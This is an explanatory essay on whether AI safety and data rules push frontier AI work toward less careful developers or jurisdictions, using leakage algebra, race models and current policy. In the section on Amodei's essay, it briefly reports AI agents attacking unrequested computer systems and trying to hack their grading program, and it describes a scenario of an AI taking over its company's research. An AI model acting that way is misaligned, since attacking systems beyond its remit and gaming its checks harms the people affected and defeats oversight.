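# Do legal and safety constraints push frontier AI development toward less careful jurisdictions?

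## What it would mean for constraints to push AI work elsewhere

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Governments have begun to limit that work by law, and companies have made their own promises about how they will do it. A common objection to such limits is that if one country or company slows down, the work will continue in a place or with a developer that takes less care, leaving the world no safer and perhaps less safe.

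A legislator who believes that constraints push AI work elsewhere has reason to keep domestic rules light or to wait until other countries agree to the same ones, while one who doubts it can act alone. The question became more pressing in September 2026. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) reported that revelations about AI models hacking servers and a prominent resignation at the developer Anthropic had intensified a debate over slowing AI down. Most frontier work takes place in the United States, so American rules could displace the most work. Since 2025, however, the federal government has mostly opposed adding constraints. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Trump administration has focused on winning a race with China and removing regulation it considers burdensome.

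Legal scholars call part of the problem regulatory arbitrage, in which companies use the differences between legal systems to escape the stricter ones. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments now compete through their AI, privacy and intellectual property rules, and must weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, where each country has different rules. Lancieri thinks this may produce clubs of like-minded countries with common rules. The argument draws on past cases from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, so it gives a reason to expect some arbitrage in AI but doesn't show how much there is.

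### The constraints now in force

A data constraint is a rule, such as privacy or copyright law, on what information a developer may use to train or run a model. A safety constraint is a rule or company commitment that requires a developer to test, add safeguards, wait or stop because a model may be dangerous. People often call both "regulation", so when a privacy dispute delays a chatbot in Europe, they can mistake the delay for evidence about the effects of safety testing. Five constraints, or groups of them, matter most as of early December 2026.

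The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how AI developers can use personal data. Developers who train on such data often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use it without asking for consent. An opinion from the board of Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB, 2024) accepted this ground for both building and running models, provided the developer passes a three-step test, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The practice has remained legally contested, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed on a text that would write the practice into the GDPR. That text is only a negotiating position. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027,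 and talks between the institutions will follow, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The constraint is therefore still in force, but the EU is moving toward loosening it.

The EU AI Act contains constraints of both kinds. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand access to a model, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or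 recall a model. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The rules on high-risk uses, such as those in education and migration, take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. The large American developers say they comply. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which publishes training data summaries under the Act.

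California's SB 53, a safety constraint that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. Outside audits are optional, and developers only have to disclose whether they had one. A year before signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

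There is no federal statute of this kind, but on 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump, a one-page pact on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation made formal, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". It states no penalty, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In early December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors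 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some constraints on AI companies are commitments they make themselves. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the leading ones publish their own safety frameworks. CSIS counts the Seoul text among the lightest it compared. A company can still choose to hold back a product, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

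These constraints differ greatly in how much reason they give developers to leave. A developer that dislikes the Accord doesn't need to go abroad, because it can break the promise at home without legal penalty under the pact. The AI Act does have penalties, but several of its sanctions affect whether a model is available in the European market, so a developer might respond by selling there late or not at all, without moving any computers.

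### Lag, relocation and substitution

"Pushing work elsewhere" can refer to three quite different events.

A lag is the time between a product's release in one place and its release in another. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 and to EU users four months later, in July. It could release the same product later in the EU without moving any development work.

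Relocation means that a developer moves its own work to another jurisdiction, which is a country, state or union with its own laws. For example, a Californian company would be relocating if it moved its next training run, the long computation that produces a model, to a data centre in the Gulf in the hope of avoiding SB 53.

Substitution happens when another developer gains the work, customers or lead that a constrained developer gives up. For example, if a rival had offered a model about as capable as Mythos to anyone who wanted it, the customers Anthropic turned away could have gone to that rival.

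Leakage is relocation or substitution toward less careful places or developers, caused by a constraint. When companies build data centres abroad for cheap electricity, that is not leakage, because they would have done so under any safety law. Nor is it leakage when a developer leaves California for a country with equally demanding tests, or when a customer switches to an equally careful rival. A lag by itself is never leakage, but it can lead to leakage if people tire of waiting, adopt a less careful developer's product and stay with it.

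The effect of constraints could show in release dates, where training runs take place, where companies are based, and who leads. Release dates are public and easy to compare, which is presumably why so much of the argument is about them, but they can reveal only lags. A change in where training runs take place or where companies are based would indicate relocation. These can happen separately, since a company can rent computers overseas while its staff and legal seat stay where they were, or move its registered office and change almost nothing else. A change in who leads would indicate substitution. This is probably the most important of the four for safety, and the hardest to attribute to a rule, because a developer can also lose its lead through bad research decisions or a shortage of chips.

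### When a rule raises total harm

A rule can be effective even if some work moves to less careful developers. Its effect depends on how much work moves, how dangerous that work becomes, and how much safer the rule makes the work that stays. The leakage rate is the share of the work dropped because of a constraint that less careful developers take up. If a rule leads careful developers to drop ten projects and less careful ones take up four of them, the leakage rate is 40%.

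Algebra gives the rate at which a rule starts to do net harm. Suppose a careful developer does Q units of work, each with an expected harm of c (the chance of something going wrong multiplied by the damage if it does). Total expected harm before the rule is Qc.

The rule cuts the developer's work by D units and lowers the harm on the rest to c′ per unit, so the developer now causes (Q − D)c′. A share L of the missing D units reappears elsewhere, at a higher harm of x per unit, which adds LDx. Total harm has risen if

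(Q − D)c′ + LDx > Qc

Taking the first term over to the right-hand side gives LDx > Q(c − c′) + Dc′, and dividing by Dx gives the break-even condition:

**L > [Q(c − c′) + Dc′] / (Dx)**

The fraction divides the harm that the rule prevents at the careful developer by the harm that would result if less careful developers took up all the displaced work.

If Q = 100, D = 10, c = 1 and x = 3, the careful developer gives up a tenth of its work and the less careful one is three times as dangerous per unit. The bottom of the fraction is 30. If the rule makes the remaining work no safer, c′ is still 1, the top is 10, and harm rises once leakage passes 33%. If the rule makes the remaining work a tenth safer, c′ is 0.9, the top is 100 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 19, and the threshold is 63%. The threshold nearly doubles because the modest safety improvement applies to all 90 units that stay with the careful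 developer.

Other values of x and c′, with Q, D and c unchanged, give these thresholds:

| Harm per unit elsewhere (x) | Remaining work no safer (c′ = 1) | A tenth safer (c′ = 0.9) | A fifth safer (c′ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 140% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 28% |

A threshold above 100% means that the rule lowers total harm even if every displaced unit reappears elsewhere. The bottom row best supports opponents of strict rules. If the alternative developer is ten times as dangerous, very little leakage can cancel a rule's benefit, and even a rule that makes the remaining work a fifth safer increases total harm once leakage passes 28%. The left-hand column is unfavorable to rules that add paperwork but no safety, because their threshold is only c divided by x.

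The threshold also depends on the amount of work displaced, D. If the rule in the middle cell displaced fifty units instead of ten, its threshold would fall from 63% to 37%. In a pure lag, where a model is built on schedule but goes on sale late in one region, D may be zero, leaving no displaced work to leak.

These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the benefits of the work. A rule that removes ten units also removes any good those units would have done, and a full accounting would weigh that loss against the harm avoided. The formula also adds up harm unit by unit, which suits accidents and everyday misuse better than it suits a race, where the danger may depend mostly on which developer reaches some capability first.

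L is the hardest of these quantities to estimate because it depends on what developers would have done without the rule, which nobody can observe. Economists faced the same difficulty after the United States tightened its drug law in 1962. Fewer new medicines were introduced, and they often reached patients abroad first, a delay that came to be called the drug lag. The comparison is useful because the dispute also involved weighing the safety gained from a rule against products that came late or went elsewhere, and because economists have had decades to measure the effect and find their mistakes.

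## The view that constraints hand frontier work to less careful developers

People who expect a lot of leakage argue that developers can do frontier work in many places, and that rivals are close enough behind to take up whatever a constrained developer gives up. In their view, a rule binds only the developers who obey it, and whoever leads afterwards will also set the standards that others follow. They conclude that a country that constrains its own developers loses some of the work, along with its influence over how carefully anyone does it. In the break-even formula, they think L and x are both high.

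### Mobile work

The most detailed argument from a frontier developer that rules can push AI work abroad is about copyright. The British government had proposed letting developers mine copyrighted works for training data unless the owners reserved their rights. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI asked for a broad exception without that opt-out. When asked how Britain could get developers to train there, OpenAI answered that developers choose a location by how clear its rules are, how easily they can comply and what they would pay for infrastructure. It said that complex and expensive requirements would give them a reason to train elsewhere.

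OpenAI expected data centres and researchers to follow the training runs. Data centres tie up money for years, it argued, so companies build them where the law clearly allows their work. It cited Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American AI infrastructure, which it said was possible because American copyright law has exceptions such as fair use. OpenAI also said Britain might lag behind other countries and get less capable models, and that developers would probably give the British market lower priority if Britain required more disclosure than other countries did.

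OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, and it listed energy prices and planning rules alongside copyright, so even a move abroad would be hard to attribute to copyright law. *Permission to learn*, from the British think tank Onward, makes an argument similar to OpenAI's and names the United States, Japan and Singapore as the places developers prefer. But copyright law constrains the data used for training, and a developer that trains in Japan for copyright reasons may test its model exactly as it would have in London.

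Copyright is unusually easy to escape by moving because it is territorial, as OpenAI stressed when it argued against applying British law to models trained abroad. A safety rule can apply to any model sold in a market, wherever the developer trained it. OpenAI expected developers with a European presence to follow whatever labelling standards the EU's AI Office accepted, which suggests that a large market's rules can bind companies based elsewhere.

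In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including European founders and investors, signed an open letter against the draft AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models. They warned that innovative companies could move their activities abroad and that investors could withdraw their money from European AI. They were predicting the effects of a draft, but the rules they opposed were much closer to safety constraints than copyright rules are.

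### Rivals who don't have to obey

In American politics the argument is mostly about China. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day later he argued online that China would benefit most from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

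In those same posts, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026). This fits badly with a safety argument about leakage, which requires that the danger be real and that Chinese developers handle it worse. If the danger is a hoax, America would lose money and power when work moves to China, but nobody would be less safe. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came closer to the safety argument. He wanted some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but thought that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

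The administration had already made parts of the argument in writing. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributed American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". An earlier White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), connects leadership to standards by describing exports as a way to spread American standards and governance models and to reduce reliance on adversaries' systems.

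That last step is plausible for technical standards, since customers often build around their supplier's product. It's less plausible for safety, because a country that buys American models can still write its own safety law or have none. And if the leader's practices do spread, a leader that stays ahead by requiring little care will spread lax practices.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the executives Trump was answering had supported a coordinated slowdown. The leakage argument is strongest against a slowdown by one country or company. If Chinese developers slowed down as well, they couldn't take up the work that American ones dropped. The objection would then be that China might not agree to slow down, or might not keep its word.

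### Rules as moves in a competition

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that while governments compete through their rules, companies also act strategically and sometimes try to get the rules written in their own favour. Common international rules would leave companies less to gain from choosing among jurisdictions, but the three scholars expect conflicting interests and high stakes to obstruct such rules and push countries toward isolationism.

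OpenAI's submission is a good example of this behaviour. The company urged Britain to set itself apart from the EU and become "the AI capital of Europe" by choosing looser copyright rules. A government may relax its rules if it believes a company will otherwise leave. The company then stays and takes less care, so the threat of leakage makes its work less safe even though no work has moved. What companies tell a consultation is also weak evidence of what they will do, because a developer that would accept a strict rule can still win a looser one by saying that it would leave.

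### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who understand the danger and cut corners anyway. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

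Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. That raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

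**s = µ / (en)**

with s capped at 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom bears the cost of its own recklessness. A higher µ increases safety, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It would rather lose than do that as long as the leader's safety level is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. Close rivalry is therefore dangerous in this model, even though the most capable team always wins.

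With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

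These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that every precaution slows development, and that neither customers nor courts reward care. In practice, developers release a series of AI models, and some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The results also assume that all teams have the same attitude to risk, so none is inherently less careful than the others.

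The model also doesn't include a regulator, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a rule binds one team, but a rule is easy to add. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and a lead of 0.3. Without a rule, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If a law forces the leader to take full precautions, the second team can win at any safety level below 0.7 and has no reason to go much lower. The less careful developer then wins, as opponents of the rule would predict, but the risk falls to about 30%. With a lead of 0.6, the same rule raises the risk from 40% to about 60%. A third team outside the rule could also bring back some of the pressure to take fewer precautions.

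The case against one-sided rules is much stronger if the rival is careless whatever anyone else does. Suppose the rival always chooses a safety level of 0.1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then win with a level just under 0.4, for a risk of about 60%. If a law forces the leader to take full precautions, the rival wins and the risk is 90%. So it matters a great deal whether rivals are careless because they are racing or would be careless anyway.

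### Rival-release clauses in company safety policies

Some developers have written similar reasoning into their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. The announcement requirement would let outsiders see when the clause is used, and OpenAI announced no such adjustment in 2025.

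Under a comparable provision in a footnote to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause training even if others didn't when its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic didn't invoke the footnote against a particular rival, but both the footnote and the rewrite reflect the fear that others would do the work if it held back.

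The claim that one more unsafe system adds little risk is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever capable model is easiest to get, so one developer's safeguards achieve little once an equally capable model is available without them. The claim is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because each additional poorly controlled system adds another chance for something to go wrong.

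### Claims that evidence could refute

For the view to hold, several things must be true, and each of them could turn out to be false:

- Safety constraints change where developers work or how much they do. If developers under a strict rule train in the same places and at the same pace as similar developers outside it, there is no displaced work to leak.
- When work does move, the constraint is the reason. The claim fails if the moves follow cheap power, chips or copyright law and would have happened under any safety rule.
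- Where the feared leakage is substitution, rivals can take up the work soon, and do more of it than they would have done anyway. A rival that stays just as far behind when the leader slows down, or falls further back, would count against this.
- The developers who gain really are less careful, as measured by their testing, safeguards and record of incidents, and they would be so even without a race.
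- The rule can't reach them. Foreign developers who adopt the same safeguards to keep access to a large market would be evidence against this.
- Leakage is above the break-even rate for the rule in question.

The argument about standards also depends on other countries and companies copying the leader's safety practices when they buy its products. If buyers of American models keep writing their own safety rules, or have none, losing the lead would reduce American influence over safety by less than the administration assumes.

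## The views that the effect is small or can be contained

Some critics of the leakage argument expect a low leakage rate under any sensible rule, because they think safety rules displace little work and a large market's rules also bind foreign developers. Others accept that a rival could take up the work of a developer that slows down, and look for ways to slow down without letting that happen. They expect a low leakage rate only if governments work to keep it low.

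### Whether rules cost much speed

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that countries are competing over AI. Abiri thinks a country could gain by dropping its safety rules only if the rules slow developers down a lot, the lead gained by dropping them lasts, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

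Much of the evidence on speed comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after 2012, while approvals rose. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to market by 40% for firms that first tested their products under its supervision. Abiri concludes that clear rules with fixed timetables can speed up development. But these examples compare a slow process with a faster one. Leakage depends on how a rule compares with having no rule, and even the faster drug review typically takes about ten months.

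Abiri also concedes that bad rules slow companies down. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. Abiri therefore claims only that well-designed rules slow companies little, and legislators would still have to design such rules.

China provides some of the most relevant evidence, because opponents of American rules often assume that Chinese developers face none. Since 2023 Chinese law has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. This weakens the idea that China lets its developers do as they like, but also the claim that rules barely slow development.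 Abiri reports, however, that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork. The rules also require models to respect "core socialist values", so passing an assessment may show more about a model's politics than about its dangerous capabilities.

Abiri discusses whether leads last, citing Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that site fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China at the time. Abiri thinks Chinese developers caught up anyway because AI is getting cheaper to build, many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know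 to new employers.

Scores like these can exaggerate how far rivals have caught up, because the gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach full marks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that in November 2026 Amodei still thought American developers were ahead of China, though rarely by more than six to twelve months.

Abiri's evidence of a short lead also supports both sides of the argument. If Chinese developers can match any advance within months, the United States gains little by giving up safety for speed. But the same developers could then quickly take up whatever American companies dropped, so substitution looks easier.

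### How a large market exports its rules

A country's rules can also affect developers outside it. If a strict rule applies to every AI model sold in a large market, a foreign company can comply everywhere, make a separate version for that market, or leave the market and lose the profit it makes there. The company will comply everywhere if doing so costs less than both the total cost of a separate version and the profit it would lose by leaving.

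In a hypothetical case where K is $100 million, V is $150 million and M is $500 million, the company sells the compliant model worldwide, so the rule also protects people in countries that don't have it. If a second version becomes cheaper to make and V falls to $20 million, the company makes two versions, and the rule protects only people in countries that have it.

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in 1995, using the example of California's car emission standards, which other American states copied. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later set out five conditions for the same effect in the EU: the market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce the rule, its lawmakers must want strict standards, companies must be unable to escape the rule by moving whatever it covers, and making separate versions for different markets must be expensive. *A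 California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2022) applied this reasoning to AI.

Josephson gave an 80% chance that a California rule on training data would spread. The rule would require safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Most web pages don't show where their writers live, so a developer can't remove Californians' information from its data, wherever it trains. Developers also choose data before training, so a second version would require training a second model. California already had a privacy agency, and its voters had strengthened its privacy law in 2020.

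Josephson put the chance at only 20% for a rule that applied above a certain amount of training computation. One reason was that hardly anyone in 2022 was calling for limits on model size. The other was that a developer could save a copy of its model before training reached the threshold, then sell that copy in California and the finished model everywhere else, which would make V small.

Josephson's third estimate, for rules that are stricter for riskier uses, was again 80%. It relied on an earlier study by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who expected parts of the EU's draft AI Act to spread in this way.

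These figures are one person's judgements, and the 20% now looks too low. The EU AI Act uses training computation to help decide which models face extra duties, so the political demand that Josephson couldn't find has appeared. The half-trained copy is also less attractive than it sounds, because it would compete with rivals' finished models in one of the world's richest markets.

Josephson notes that a rule tied to sales is harder to escape than one tied to the place of training. But Bradford points out that the EU can block a product far more easily than it can police what people do abroad. If a foreign developer uses a dangerous model only inside its own offices, there is no product to block. California or the EU could make access to its market depend on how a company behaves in its home country, but it would then have to inspect that behaviour.

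### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A safety rule can fail even if no development moves to another jurisdiction. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, and the companies agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then builds the model to a chosen safety level, and the specialist, having seen that level, raises it. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

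In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose that revenue equals b₁, that the companies split it equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. Their payoffs are then:

**Developer: b₁/2 − b₀²**

**Specialist: b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)²**

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The total is 0.5.

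Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it takes part. The developer earns more than it did without the rule, and the product is slightly less safe.

The model gives these results for four different rules:

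| Minimum safety level | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get some. The reduction is greater when the developer has the larger share. A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but it leaves the specialist with no profit and so no reason to stay in business.

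In the last row both companies earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Promising each other to take more care couldn't produce this result. Once the developer has added its 0.5, the specialist can break its promise and add only 0.25, which raises its own payoff to 0.313 and cuts the developer's to 0.125. The developer can anticipate this, so it won't invest. A legal minimum for both companies commits them in a way that neither can break, so both have a reason to want it.

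If real rules worked like this, companies would have little reason to move to avoid them, but the model includes no foreign rivals and assumes that customers pay for safety. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, precautions only slow a developer down. The commitment argument is therefore more convincing for medical software, whose buyers care about safety, than for a race to build the most powerful AI. The EU AI Act will impose duties on both kinds of company once its rules on high-risk uses take effect.

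### Amodei's plan to slow down without losing the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind the September dispute with Trump, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

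The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei expects them to need government help, because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult.
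3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips.

Together these steps would make leakage less likely. The evaluators would let rivals check whether a company that promised to slow down had done so. Agreement among democracies would keep American developers from taking one another's customers. Export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers far enough behind that American developers could slow down and still lead. Abiri doubts that the controls can do this, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that roughly matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 with chips covered by the controls. It may also be hard to win China's cooperation on safety while denying it chips.

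Amodei turned the plan into proposals for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their capabilities. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if a government agency extended the period, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

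The waiting period restricts a company's internal research but not its sales. A developer could keep its customers while it waited, which removes one of the ways rivals gain from a slowdown. Its research would still slow somewhat compared with that of a foreign developer outside the law.

Anthropic adopted a wait by itself, but one less than a quarter as long as the shortest that Amodei wants in law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, although safety and security work can continue. The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Parekh reports that Amodei described these steps as experiments and thought six weeks was a lot to give up when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The gap between Anthropic's rule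 and his proposed law makes sense if Amodei fears substitution, because the company's rule slows only Anthropic, while a law would also slow its American rivals.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants to stay near the front to encourage what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Safety practices would then spread from the leader to its rivals, which is the opposite of leakage. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he admits that a careful leader also speeds up the whole field. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met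 "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### The case for an early pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Amodei's plan goes in the right direction but not nearly far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the evaluators, the testing and the waiting period, but wants a longer wait because the group's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the most dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

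The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home can't provide enough time. On Amodei's own figures, if American developers slow down by a year or two and their lead is at most a year, they will lose it unless Chinese developers slow down as well. Even Amodei's more optimistic plan therefore seems to need either China's cooperation or export controls that work better than they have so far.

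The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work, going as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

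This fallback accepts much of the leakage argument. The group doesn't want America to stop permanently while China continues, so it disagrees with opponents of a slowdown mostly about whether China would agree to a deal. Pausing before the talks might persuade Chinese leaders that the offer is sincere, or it might give them a reason to drag out the talks while their developers catch up.

A pause on research would also address dangers that arise before a model is released, which delaying release can't. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, a company's AI takes over its research and builds a dangerous successor before the end of 2027. *Beware delaying public deployment* uses the scenario to argue that a rule aimed only at public release would come too late, because the danger would already exist inside the company. Such a rule would also widen the gap between the models companies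 use themselves and those the public can see, leaving society less able to understand what was coming.

Some critics think even a longer waiting period would be a mistake, because it would let the race go on. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period slows the car to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

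### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for earlier medical advances. The rest is about facts, on which the three views differ as follows:

| Question | Strict rules cause a lot of leakage | Leakage is exaggerated | Leakage is real but manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do safety rules slow a developer down? | Enough to cost it the lead | Very little, if the rules are well designed | By weeks or months, depending on the rule |
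| How soon could Chinese developers catch up? | Soon, if American developers slow down | Within months, even if America drops its rules | Usually within a year, or later if export controls work |
| Do one country's rules reach foreign developers? | Mostly not | Often, because they want its customers | Not enough, so governments must also make agreements |
| Does taking care cost a company business? | Yes, and less careful rivals gain it | Not where customers pay for safety | Yes, but careful companies also attract staff and customers |
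| Would China hold its own developers back? | No, or it wouldn't keep its word | It already does to some extent | Possibly, so talks are worth trying |

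## How economists measured the American drug lag

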